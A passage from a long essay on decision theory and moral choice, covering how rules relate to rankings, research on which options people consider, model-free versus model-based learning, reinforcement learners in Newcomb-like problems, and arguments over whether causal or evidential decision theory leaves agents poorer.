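Will_Sawin, whose question had started the argument in *Rationality Quotes*, proposed a more general way to turn rules into rankings. Suppose a morality determines only whether it is permissible to change one state of the world into another. We can then define state B as at least as good as state A if it is permissible to change A into B. This gives a complete ranking as long as three things are true:

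- It is always permissible to leave things as they are.
- For any two states, it is permissible to move in at least one direction.
- If two moves are permissible, then so is the single move that combines them.

Will_Sawin's example of a morality that doesn't fit involves a sack of gold. It is wrong to steal the gold from its owner and give it to someone else, and on a strict view of property, it is also wrong to steal it back. Neither move is permissible, so neither state is at least as good as the other.

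Will_Sawin thought this was a fault in the morality. Suppose one button would transfer a billionaire's fortune to someone else, and a second would return it and also give everyone a chocolate-chip cookie. A person with the strict view refuses to press either button. Yet the only net effect of pressing both would be that everyone gets a free cookie, which this person would presumably welcome.

Another participant asked whether the world after the first button contains someone who stole the money. If it does, pressing both buttons leads to a world with two thefts in its history, which differs from today's world by more than the cookies. The participant suggested including the history of who did what to whom in the description of each state. That answers the cookie example, just as counting a broken promise as part of the outcome answers the utilitarian.

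A critic objected to the whole approach. If a move is permissible because of the kind of move it is, such as one that respects certain rights or comes from certain intentions, then the ranking is derived from the permissible moves and can't explain why they are permissible. Will_Sawin's side answered that it is simpler to talk about good states than good moves. The critic replied that they were discussing what is right, "not how to most efficiently determine it".

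The critic seems to be right about explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares someone who thinks lying is wrong because God forbids it with someone who thinks it is wrong because histories without violations of the Ten Commandments rank higher. The two agree about every act but give different reasons. Brown avoids the problem by claiming only that the right acts coincide with the best outcomes, not that the outcomes make them right.

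It also matters to anyone making a decision. They can't use such a ranking to find out whether they may take the gold, because they would already have to know that to construct the ranking.

### Options that people don't consider

Ethics may also affect which actions get onto the list at all. The psychologists Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman tested this in three studies, reported in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* (2017). They asked participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, whether various events were possible or impossible. Some of the events were immoral, some were irrational and some broke the laws of nature.

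Participants were more likely to call immoral acts impossible when they had to answer quickly than when they had time to reflect. The same was true of irrational acts, to a lesser extent. Phillips and Cushman then found a similar pattern when they asked what a person "could", "might" or "may" do, so the result doesn't depend on the word "possible".

Judgements about whether someone was forced to act depend on whether the person had an alternative. These judgements matched people's quick answers about what was possible better than their reflective ones. So even when people have time to think about whether somebody had a choice, they seem to rely on a list of options that already leaves out the immoral ones.

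Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the basic effect in *The moral landscape of war*. Related experiments have found a stronger effect in young children. Three- to five-year-olds are about as likely to say that stealing is impossible and would take magic as they are to say this about breaking a physical law.

Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that when ordinary people call something impossible, they are trying to be practical rather than perfectly accurate, so they concentrate on the things worth their time. Phillips makes the same point in TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*. A person could do endless things in any situation, and most of the immoral ones wouldn't solve the problem anyway, so ignoring them is a useful shortcut.

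Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and concluded that people by default consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable. If this is right, people apply some of their values before they predict any results. Someone who needs to get to the airport, for example, would not consider stealing a car, so they would never pair that action with a predicted result and rank it.

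*If Veganism Is Not a Choice* describes the same thing in adults who aren't under time pressure. Buying meat doesn't occur to some vegans as a possibility, so they never have to reject it. The article quotes the philosopher Iris Murdoch: "I can only choose within the world I can see". For Murdoch, seeing the world clearly takes moral imagination and effort, so a person's ethics has already affected their options by the time they choose.

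These findings describe how people think and don't justify leaving immoral acts off the list. The shortcut works because immoral acts are usually bad solutions, but sometimes one is a good solution. A participant in the 2011 thread thought Jean Valjean, in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, was right to steal bread for a starving child, since the duty to feed the child overrides the duty not to steal. Someone who never lists theft can't reach that conclusion, however much they care about the child, while someone who lists it and ranks it very low still can if the alternative is bad enough.

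## Can an agent choose without consulting any action-outcome pairs?

Someone who would never think of stealing a car to get to the airport still has a list of other ways to get there. A thermostat keeps a room warm without any such list. It turns on the heating when the room gets too cold, but it doesn't represent what would happen if it left the heating off.

Anna Salamon describes the kind of procedure a thermostat lacks, and calls it a could/would/should algorithm. It has three steps.

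1. List the actions the agent "could" take.
2. Estimate the payoff the agent "would" get from each one.
3. Take the action with the highest estimate, which is the one the agent "should" take.

A lookup table stores one action for each input and skips all three steps. A person who always tells the truth without considering the consequences also skips them.

Salamon finds it puzzling that could/would/should algorithms are so common. People, some animals and most game-playing programs roughly follow them. But each is a physical system that will take only one action, so it isn't obvious why working out payoffs for actions it won't take should help. One commenter replied that people rarely choose this way, and usually go with a gut feeling and find reasons for it afterwards. That may be true of most choices, but someone comparing three mortgages does something close to Salamon's three steps.

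The payoff in the second step can be a bare number that the agent stores for each action, without any record of what the action leads to. The agent can then compare these numbers even though it has no action-outcome pairs.

### Two meanings of "consequentialist"

A consequentialist decision algorithm predicts the outcome of each option and takes the option whose outcome it ranks highest. In ethics, a consequentialist is someone who judges acts by their outcomes, whether or not they use such an algorithm to choose their own acts. An agent can also use the algorithm without accepting that ethical standard.

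A burglar who compares houses by the likely takings and the risk of arrest is using a consequentialist algorithm, but may have no view about what makes an act right. Conversely, someone may believe that only results make acts right and still follow a rule when tempted to lie, rather than weigh up the results, because people in that position tend to exaggerate the benefits of lying.

The 2011 thread ran the two together. Will_Sawin's complaint about Nozick concerned the standard, while the argument over the ransom concerned the procedure.

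### Four robots on one errand

Suppose a robot carries medicine from a pharmacy to a clinic by one of three routes. It loses 1 point for each minute the trip takes. One route crosses a private garden, and the robot loses 8 points if the owner complains. Today the bridge is closed and the owner is away, and the robot has received a message about both.

| Route | Ordinary day | Today |
|---|---|---|
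| Bridge | 4 minutes: −4 | 15 minutes, because the robot has to turn back: −15 |
| Road | 6 minutes: −6 | 6 minutes: −6 |
| Garden | 2 minutes and a complaint: −10 | 2 minutes and no complaint: −2 |

A robot with the fixed rule "take the bridge" loses 15 points today, and will lose 15 every day until the bridge reopens.

Another robot learns a value for each route from experience. After many ordinary days, its values are −4 for the bridge, −6 for the road and −10 for the garden, so it also takes the bridge. The robot can't use the message because it has stored no link between a closed bridge and a long trip. After each trip, it moves the value of the route it took one-tenth of the way towards the actual result. The bridge's value falls from −4 to −5.1 today and to −6.09 tomorrow, so the robot takes the road on the third day. An observer might think the robot respects private property, because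 it stays out of the garden throughout even though nobody is there to complain, but it does so because the garden has the lowest value.

A robot with a model of the town uses the message to predict today's results, and goes through the garden.

The last robot has the same model, but removes any route across private land before it compares results, so it takes the road. Nozick thought of rights this way in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he called them side constraints, meaning limits on what one may do in pursuit of a goal. Suppose crossing one garden would stop two other robots from crossing two more. A robot that only counted each trespass as a bad result would cross the garden to keep the total down, but a robot with a side constraint would not.

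The four designs need different things at the moment of choice.

| Design | From physics | From a selection rule | From ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Enough to find the bridge | Nothing | Nothing beyond the rule itself |
| Learned values | No predictions, only past trips | Nothing explicit | A score for each past result |
| Outcome model | A prediction for each route | What to hold fixed when imagining each route | A ranking of results |
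| Filter, then model | A prediction for each permitted route | What to hold fixed when imagining each permitted route | A list of forbidden acts and a ranking of results |

The selection rule is easy to miss in this example because the owner's absence doesn't depend on the robot. Suppose instead that the owner predicts the robot's route each morning and stays at home whenever they expect it to use the garden. The robot knows that the owner is away today, and if it holds that fixed, the garden is worth −2. If it considers its whole policy, as an agent following UDT does, a policy of using the garden is worth about −10, because the owner would have been at home to complain. Only the two robots with models can make this comparison, and the one with the filter rules out the garden before comparing outcomes.

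A filter can also remove too many options. If the road were private as well and the bridge were still closed, the robot with the filter would have to take the slow route. If all three routes were private, it would have nothing left to compare, and its programmers would have to add a default such as staying put. But staying put also has an outcome, since the clinic would get no medicine.

### "Do not cause a death"

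The robot needs only a map to obey a ban on crossing private land. But to obey a ban on causing a death, it has to predict each route's outcome before it can tell which routes to remove. The filter then depends on the same action-outcome pairs as the comparison that follows it.

It also depends on probabilities. Any trip through a town has some tiny chance of killing someone, so a ban on every such risk would rule out every route. If the ban applies only above a certain risk, the robot has to work out the probability of a death *if* it takes the road, and decision theories disagree about what this "if" means.

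An agent can also cause a death that would have happened anyway. In Hedden's example of the two rocks, your throw would break a window that was going to break anyway. If the target were a person, a ban on causing deaths would forbid the throw, but a ban on causing deaths that wouldn't otherwise happen might permit it. To apply the second ban, you have to know what would happen if you didn't throw.

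The ransom case shows that the choice of selection rule can matter too. Suppose an agent's rule is never to do anything that leads to a kidnapping. The rule lets them pay if they vary only what they do now and this payment won't encourage other kidnappers, but it forbids paying if they consider their whole policy.

Programmers can avoid these questions by replacing the ban with something the robot can check directly, such as a speed limit near pedestrians. The robot can then obey without considering any counterfactuals, but whoever chose the limit presumably asked how many people would die at different speeds.

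### Actions and outcomes in human judgement

People seem to combine several of these designs. Cushman (2013) argues that human moral judgement depends partly on the values people attach to actions themselves and partly on those they attach to expected outcomes. The paper draws on research into reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and punishments. A model-based learner predicts where its actions lead, like the robot with a model of the town. A model-free learner stores only a value for each action in each situation.

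Animals appear to have both systems. In one standard experiment, researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it loses interest in food, and then put it back with the lever. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing, which suggests that the value has become attached to the pressing itself. Under others it presses less, as if it knows that the lever brings only food.

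Much of the evidence in humans comes from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Most people say it is right to flip a switch that diverts the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. Few say it is right to push someone in front of the trolley to stop it, although the same number of people would die. On Cushman's account, comparing outcomes favours saving the five in both cases. But pushing people, unlike flipping switches, has usually gone badly in the past, so the action itself has a negative value. Cushman therefore predicts that people will think it worse to push someone with their hands than with their buttocks, even if the force is the same, because harmful pushes usually involve hands.

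The trolley results have other possible explanations. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on such dilemmas, describes a model that allows for a general preference for or against acting. Someone who refuses to push may be reluctant to act in general.

Cushman and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to perform pretend harmful acts, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer or firing a replica gun at an experimenter. Everyone knew that nobody would get hurt. Even so, the participants' blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, more than when they made similar harmless movements. People who only watched the pretend harm reacted no more than people in the harmless condition. If the thought of an injury caused the reaction, the watchers should have reacted too.

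In related studies, people rated how upset they would feel about acts without bad outcomes, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and about bad outcomes without acts, such as seeing a footballer break a leg. Their dislike of the acts strongly predicted whether they would reject sacrificing one person to save more, even when they did the two tasks two years apart. Their dislike of the outcomes predicted this weakly or not at all.

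The account may also explain why people think it worse to poison someone than to withhold an antidote. A model-free system attaches values to the actions available. Doing nothing is always available, so it may never acquire a strong value of its own. In a brain-imaging study, people who condemned harmful omissions more had more activity in regions linked to deliberate control, but the researchers found no such relationship for harmful actions.

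People also distinguish between harming someone as a means and harming them as a side effect. Diverting the trolley would still save the five if the person on the side track jumped clear, but pushing someone in front of it would not save the five if that person jumped clear. Cushman suggests that people needn't apply this counterfactual test each time. Anyone who plans to push has to adopt "harm this person" as a step in the plan, and people may have learned to avoid such steps.

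*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) independently matched judging by outcomes with model-based choice and judging by rules with model-free choice. It also added a third system that responds to rewards and punishments by reflex. Later evidence gives the match some support. In exploratory analyses, *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* reports that people who more strongly rejected harming one person to help several also tended to be more model-free when learning to avoid hurting others. The correlation was 0.37 among 36 people, so it accounts for only about 14% of the variation between them.

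The two systems also train each other. If someone chooses A and then hears that B would have been rewarded, signals in the brain's reward system track both the reward they got and the one they missed, and both rewards affect what they choose next. The missed reward is a counterfactual, and it can only come from a model of what leads to what. Once it has changed the value the person gives B, they can act on that value without thinking about the counterfactual again. People may also learn which system to trust. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* reports four experiments in which people relied more or less on moral rules depending on how their earlier decisions turned out.

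### Learning from an environment that predicts you

If a model-free agent represents no counterfactuals, it isn't obvious what it will do in Newcomb's problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn a value for each action while the environment responds to their policy, which includes the probability that they take each action.

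Suppose, for example, that a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, choosing at random, and other drivers don't know which kind of day it is. The car may learn that careful driving is better. But if every such car then drives carefully and people find out, they may start cutting in front of these cars, and careful driving will work less well than it did in the experiment.

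In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the probability p that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box with probability p. The average rewards are

One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

The policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But suppose an agent with this policy occasionally tries taking both, as learning agents usually do in order to explore. The opaque box is nearly always full, so it gets about 15. The value it has learned for taking both goes up, and it takes both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often and both values fall, but taking both stays 5 ahead. The agent ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5.

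Bell and colleagues proved that certain learning agents can only settle on a ratifiable policy, which is one where every action the agent takes has the highest expected reward given that it is following that policy. The result applies to agents that keep exploring, learn accurate values whenever their policy settles down, and increasingly take the action with the highest value. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. An agent that stops exploring can get stuck on taking one box and earn twice as much, because it never finds out that taking both would pay more.

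Some agents never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has gone to the city where he predicts you will be. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. If you stay with probability q, staying is worth 10(1 − q) on average and fleeing is worth 10q. These are equal only when q is 0.5, so tossing a coin is the only ratifiable policy, and it is also the best one. But a common type of agent can't settle on a coin toss because it takes its highest-valued action nearly all the time and explores only rarely, so it keeps switching cities.

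Other agents choose each action with a probability that depends on its value, so two actions with equal values are equally likely. In a variant where dying in Aleppo is worth 5, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In simulations, these agents reliably found that policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which even these agents never settle. Its only ratifiable policy is to choose evenly among the three, but an agent that gets close to this policy learns to move away from it.

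The same kind of learner can do the opposite in Newcomb's problem if the predictor works differently. In most versions, the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor would miss. An agent that tries both actions many times learns roughly the values EDT gives them, so it takes one box if the predictor is accurate enough. This fits an earlier experiment in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), where standard learning agents learned to maximise expected utility in Newcomb's problem.

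Neither learner considers what would happen if it acted differently, but because of how they explore, one behaves like a follower of CDT and the other like a follower of EDT. When the predictor knows only the agent's probabilities, a random trial is like a controlled experiment because it changes the act without changing the forecast. The agent therefore learns the averages that a follower of CDT would calculate. When the predictor also foresees the trial, the forecast changes with the act, so the agent learns the conditional averages that EDT uses.

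So an agent that represents no counterfactuals can still behave as if it had a selection rule, and its training determines which one. This claim covers only situations like those the agent trained in. An agent that acts like a follower of CDT there might not do so in new situations, and an agent whose behaviour never settles doesn't follow any of these rules for long. Behaviour may also fit several rules, since an agent following FDT would take one box too.

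Whoever gives out the rewards can also influence which decision rule an agent appears to follow. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer, who bases the score on expected utility. The agent and the overseer each have a decision theory. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the overseer follows CDT and scores each act before anyone opens the boxes. Taking both boxes will always score higher than taking one, so an agent that learns from these scores will take both, however accurate the predictor is.

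A similar effect occurs in language models. In 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. If both copies cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, neither got any. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. Suppose 8 of the 16 cooperate. Each cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and averages (7 − 8) / 15 = −0.07, while each defector averages (8 × 2) / 15 = 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, even though each answer would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. The comparison holds the other answers fixed, as a follower of CDT would. After training, the model was also 3.4 times as likely as before to say that CDT is the correct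 decision theory. The set-up was deliberately simple, so the result shows that training can have this effect but not how often it does in ordinary training.

### Learning about whole policies

Bell and colleagues suggest that an agent could avoid the problem by learning how much reward each policy brings instead of how much each action brings. They studied only simple agents, and several later papers go further. Much of this work is on performative reinforcement learning, which covers any setting where the agent's policy changes its environment.

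The usual method is to train a policy, see how the environment responds, and retrain as if the environment will stay that way. If this process settles on a policy, that policy is stable, meaning it is the best response to the environment it produces. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the only stable policy is to take both boxes.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, look for the policy that earns the most once the environment has responded to it. Their algorithm tries slightly different policies, measures what each one earns, and moves in the direction that earns more. With the boxes, an agent that takes one box half the time might try taking one box 40% and 60% of the time. These policies earn 5 + 5 × 0.4 = 7 and 5 + 5 × 0.6 = 8, so the agent should take one box more often. Chen and Huang prove that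 their algorithm reaches the best policy in a reasonable time, but only if the environment changes smoothly with the policy and the agent gets a large enough bonus for behaving randomly.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the smoothness assumption and lets the agent draw its policy at random from a mixture. A learning method can then always approach a weak kind of stability, in which no small change to the policies looks worthwhile. Running four times as many rounds halves the guaranteed limit on the shortfall. But in some environments, whatever mixture the agent uses, some very different policy looks clearly better. The paper makes progress on the failures to settle but not on Newcomb's problem, because it evaluates each rival policy in the environment that the current policy produced. That evaluation ignores how the environment would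 respond to the rival, so always taking one box still looks worse than taking both.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compares whole policies by their results in the worst case it considers possible. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the predictor's accuracy is α, always taking one box earns 10α on average and always taking both earns 10(1 − α) + 1. Taking one box is better when α is above 0.55, and the agent switched to one box at that point. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. It took one box because its programmers had built it to pair each policy with the forecast that policy would produce.

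### Can one rule replace the comparison?

A participant in the 2011 thread claimed that any consequentialist system can be written as a single rule. This is true, but only one of the two ways to do it lets the agent act without consulting action-outcome pairs.

The rule "take the action with the best predicted outcome" has the form of a duty, but an agent that obeys it still consults action-outcome pairs, because it has to list its actions, predict their outcomes and compare them.

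The other way is to work out the best action for every possible situation and store the answers in a table. The robot could then look up "bridge closed, owner away" and go through the garden without predicting anything. An agent following UDT does something like this with its policy, consulting action-outcome pairs beforehand rather than when it acts.

Tables quickly become too large. Three yes-or-no facts about the town require 8 entries, and 30 require more than a billion. Salamon gives this as part of the reason to build could/would/should algorithms. The designer of a chess program can't work out a reply to every position in advance, but the program receives the current position as input and only has to compute a reply to that one.

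A table and an algorithm that always produce the same actions will usually get the same results, but Salamon points out that this assumes nothing else about the agent matters. For example, a computer gives off heat when it runs a long calculation, and if the heat mattered as much as the action, a designer might do better with a table. A table might also do better if other people can read the agent's code. The garden's owner might leave the gate open for a robot that cannot consider the garden, but lock it against one that works out each morning whether anyone is at home.

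## What could settle which counterfactuals to use?

A designer who writes a lookup table for Newcomb's problem has to enter either "one box" or "both", so storing the answer in advance doesn't avoid the dispute between selection rules. Philosophers have looked for tests that both sides might accept, and the most popular is to see who ends up with more money.

### Who ends up richer?

Suppose 200 people face Newcomb's problem and the predictor is right about 99% of them. Half take one box and half take both.

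| | The opaque box is full | The opaque box is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people who take one box | 99 get $1,000,000 | 1 gets $0 | $990,000 |
| 100 people who take both | 1 gets $1,001,000 | 99 get $1,000 | $11,000 |

One argument against taking both boxes is that people who do it usually end up poorer than people who take one. Schwarz accepts that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, but still calls their choice irrational. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) explain in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that causalists think the payoff argument compares the wrong groups. Among 100 people with a full box, the one who took both has $1,000 more than each of the other 99. Among 100 with an empty box, the 99 who took both have $1,000 each and the other person has nothing. On this view, people who take one box are richer because the predictor gave them better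 boxes.

Both comparisons use the same 200 results, but only one compares people whose boxes had the same contents. If we compared only students who passed the exam, studying would look like a waste of effort, because we would have held fixed what studying improves. But a doctor who wants to know whether a drug works should compare patients who were equally ill to begin with. Causalists treat the contents of the box like the patient's initial illness, because the choice doesn't cause the contents. Their opponents doubt that we should always hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't cause. The amounts people won can't settle this, because we have to decide which people to compare before we can use those amounts to judge the choices.

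Yudkowsky and Soares discuss James Joyce's reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Someone could set up a game that does this by paying $100 to everyone except followers of one theory. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want theories to compete only on fair problems, but they admit that fairness is hard to define. For example, someone could punish anybody who acts as a copy of Fiona, a follower of FDT, would act. Fiona would always lose, even though the punishment depends only on what people do.

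Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Sjölander instead measures how well a population would do if someone imposed a theory on all of it, for example through education. In Newcomb's problem, which theory does better then depends on how much imposing it affects the prediction. If people are taught the theory after the prediction, a population that learns CDT comes out $1,000 per person ahead. If they are taught before it, and teaching them to take one box raises the share of full boxes by more than 0.1 percentage points, the population that takes one box does better. The measure is clear, but it compares what would happen if everyone's theory were different and some things were held fixed, so it includes its own rule for selecting counterfactuals.

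Isaacs and Levinstein also describe a case in which the payoff argument counts against EDT. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. First he goes through two rounds, each with a coloured light that is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% of the time if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red as well. His captors then erase his memory of the round, so he can't tell which round he is in. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

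If John doesn't pay, he sees an average of 1.8 red lights after tails and 0.2 after heads, so a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, the averages rise to 1.89 and 0.29, and a red light means only about an 87% chance. A follower of EDT therefore pays. But people who pay get tortured exactly as often as people who don't, and they are poorer.

A defender of EDT could count red lights instead of people, since a smaller share of the payers' red lights come before torture. Isaacs and Levinstein think this only dilutes bad news by producing more of it. That seems right, but counting people is also a choice. They conclude that any sensible decision theory is best by its own standard, and that one should argue against a theory by finding a case where its standard looks foolish.

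### Dominance and the better-informed self

The main argument for taking both boxes relies on the fact that taking both is better whatever the opaque box holds, not on averages. One option dominates another when it does at least as well in every state and better in some. According to the argument, you should take the dominant option if your choice doesn't affect which state obtains.

Kment sets out a related argument that goes back to Nozick. You would take both boxes if you knew the opaque box was full, and also if you knew it was empty. So you already know what a better-informed version of yourself would do, and it seems sensible to do the same.

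Followers of EDT accept the first half of this argument. They would take both boxes if they could see inside. In a case that Isaacs and Levinstein describe, the experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless you pay them $1. If you follow EDT and they reveal the contents, you will take both boxes whatever you see, and the predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. If you stay ignorant, you will take one box and probably find $1 million. So a follower of EDT pays $1 to avoid free information. This looks bad, although Isaacs and Levinstein are less troubled by it than by John's case, because here the payment at least prevents a later choice that you now expect to regret.

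Followers of FDT reject the first half. They would leave the $1,000 behind even if they saw the million, so they don't believe that their better-informed selves would take both.

Kment thinks the dominance principle is false as it stands, because it also supports A1 in Ahmed's bet on the past, and an agent who is certain of determinism is certain to lose the bet by choosing A1. If option A does better than option B in every state, A is guaranteed to have the higher expected utility only when the agent gives each state the same probability under both options. Otherwise B may make the good states more likely, as in the case of the student who thinks studying is pointless.

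Each decision theory has its own test for when the probabilities stay the same. Under EDT, they do if neither option is evidence about which state obtains, and under CDT, if neither option influences which state obtains. Kment also requires that the agent's credence in each state stay the same when the agent assumes that the facts beyond its influence allow A, or that they allow B.

In Newcomb's problem, if you are certain that the past leaves both choices open, the dominance argument applies and you should take both boxes. If you are certain that the past determines your choice, the argument doesn't apply.

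A causalist can reply that Kment restricts the principle to fit a theory Kment already holds. But the same objection applies to the original principle, which fits CDT. As in the prisoner's dilemma, what counts as dominant depends on the selection rule, so someone who doubts the rule has no reason to accept the principle.

### Can someone make money out of your decision theory?

Causal decision theorists can explain that they leave Newcomb's problem poorer because the predictor gave them boxes with less money. That explanation wouldn't help if they handed over money when they could have walked away. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes such a case.

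A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both of them think her prediction is 75% likely to be right. Whichever box the buyer chooses, it has a 25% chance of containing the money, so buying it is worth

0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25

An agent following EDT buys nothing. An agent following CDT reasons that its choice can't change what is in the boxes. Let p₁ and p₂ be its credences that the seller predicted it would buy the first or the second box, and p₀ its credence that she predicted it would buy neither. The first box contains $3 with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Buying that box seems to be worth at least

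0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50

so the agent buys it. As soon as it has paid, it has evidence of what the seller predicted, and it concludes that the box is probably empty.

This change of mind has a general explanation. Once you learn that you have bought the box, "if I bought it, it would be empty" is true exactly when the box is empty, so your credence in the counterfactual now equals the conditional probability that EDT uses. Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that this collapse is a problem for the debate between the two theories, and that it follows from assumptions both sides accept.

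Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows it will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. On Monday it treats that purchase like any other future event, and expects to lose $0.25 on it. So it pays the $0.20, although it could have kept all its money by refusing both offers.

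This is better evidence against CDT than the averages in Newcomb's problem. Someone who buys neither box breaks even whatever the seller predicted, so it doesn't matter which boxes they would have faced. And by CDT's own standards, a buyer who gets an empty box would have done better to buy nothing.

One causalist reply is that nobody could predict them well enough. But the seller needs to do only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer thinks at least one box is worth 0.5 × 2.10 = $1.05, while on average the box it buys contains 0.45 × 2.10, or about $0.95. People are at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. And a seller who can read a deterministic program's code can predict it perfectly.

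A buyer with a coin could toss it to choose a box. If the seller can't foresee the toss, she will be right only half the time, and the buyer will gain $0.50 on average. But she may be able to see that the buyer is tossing a coin, and could then empty both boxes. The buyer would no longer want to toss the coin, and would face the original problem again.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer make the agent use the credences it had before it started deliberating. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT in which a choice has to look best by the credences the agent has when it chooses. An agent about to buy the first box expects that box to be empty and the other to be full, so it can't settle on the first. It can't settle on the second for the same reason. It can't settle on buying nothing either, since it would then expect both boxes to be full. It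 should therefore remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the agent profits on average and does better than followers of EDT.

If the seller can foresee this, none of the agent's options is stable. Schwarz thinks it is still intuitively better to buy nothing than to buy a box, but could understand someone who says that no option is then required or forbidden. Schwarz sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right. This position is reasonable, but it gives up standard CDT's advice in this case without fully replacing it.

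Schwarz makes a similar reply to another of Ahmed's cases in *A dutch book against CDT?* You can press a button that costs you $1 if a predictor predicted that you would press it, and pays you $1 if the predictor predicted that you wouldn't. Afterwards you can bet that the prediction was right, gaining $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. You expect to take this bet because the predictor is reliable. If you press the button and then take the bet, you lose $0.50 whatever the prediction was.

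Suppose you start 70% confident that the predictor foresaw you pressing. Not pressing then seems to be worth 0.7 × (−1.50) + 0.3 × 0.50 = −$0.90, so you press and accept the loss of $0.50. But if you became convinced that you wouldn't press, you would also be convinced that the predictor had foreseen this, and not pressing would be worth $0.50. Each option looks stable once you have settled on it, and Schwarz favours a version of CDT that selects the better of the two.

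Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest another repair. The buyer might use several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each option by its worst case. In the worst case, either box is worth nearly −$1, so the buyer declines. This rule still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is $1,000 better on every distribution. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, similarly argues that in a related case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, CDT recommends the risky option only if the agent is risk-neutral.

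Having the agent choose a plan on Monday and follow it on Tuesday works less well. The agent would refuse to pay $0.20, but it would still buy a box if that were the seller's only offer. Its choices would also depend on trivial details. Suppose you decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans your brain on Friday, and you face Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If you follow the plan you would have wanted at your first decision, you take one box, because on Thursday a plan could still affect the scan. Without the peppermint decision, your first decision comes on Saturday, after the scan, so you take both boxes.

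Some cases revive the argument about whether the predictor treats people fairly. Gallow describes three boxes, A, B and C, arranged in a circle. You take one, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next box in the circle. A predictor has put nothing in the box it expects you to end up with, $100 in the next box and −$100 in the one before. If you hold A and plan to keep it, you expect A to contain nothing and B to contain $100. If you plan to swap, you expect A to contain −$100 and B to contain nothing. Either way, B seems worth $100 more than A, so a follower of CDT pays $60 for B, finds it empty and loses $60. A follower of EDT keeps A and breaks even.

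Schwarz replies that the predictor has put −$100 in the first box taken by followers of CDT and nothing in the first box taken by followers of EDT. So although both groups start with the same three boxes, the set-up favours followers of EDT, much as it does in Newcomb's problem. Someone who wasn't persuaded by that reply in Newcomb's problem is unlikely to be persuaded by it here.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "a devastating counterexample" to standard CDT. It seems to show that an agent shouldn't decide using credences that it knows its decision will overturn. But some repaired versions of CDT still recommend taking both of Newcomb's boxes, so the case doesn't settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

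### Could an experiment decide?

Doctors find out what a drug would do by running a trial. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn explain in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) that a trial's value comes from randomisation. Because chance determines who gets the drug, the treated and untreated groups are alike in other respects, and a difference in recovery is evidence of what the drug does. This holds for the trial's participants even if they are unlike most patients.

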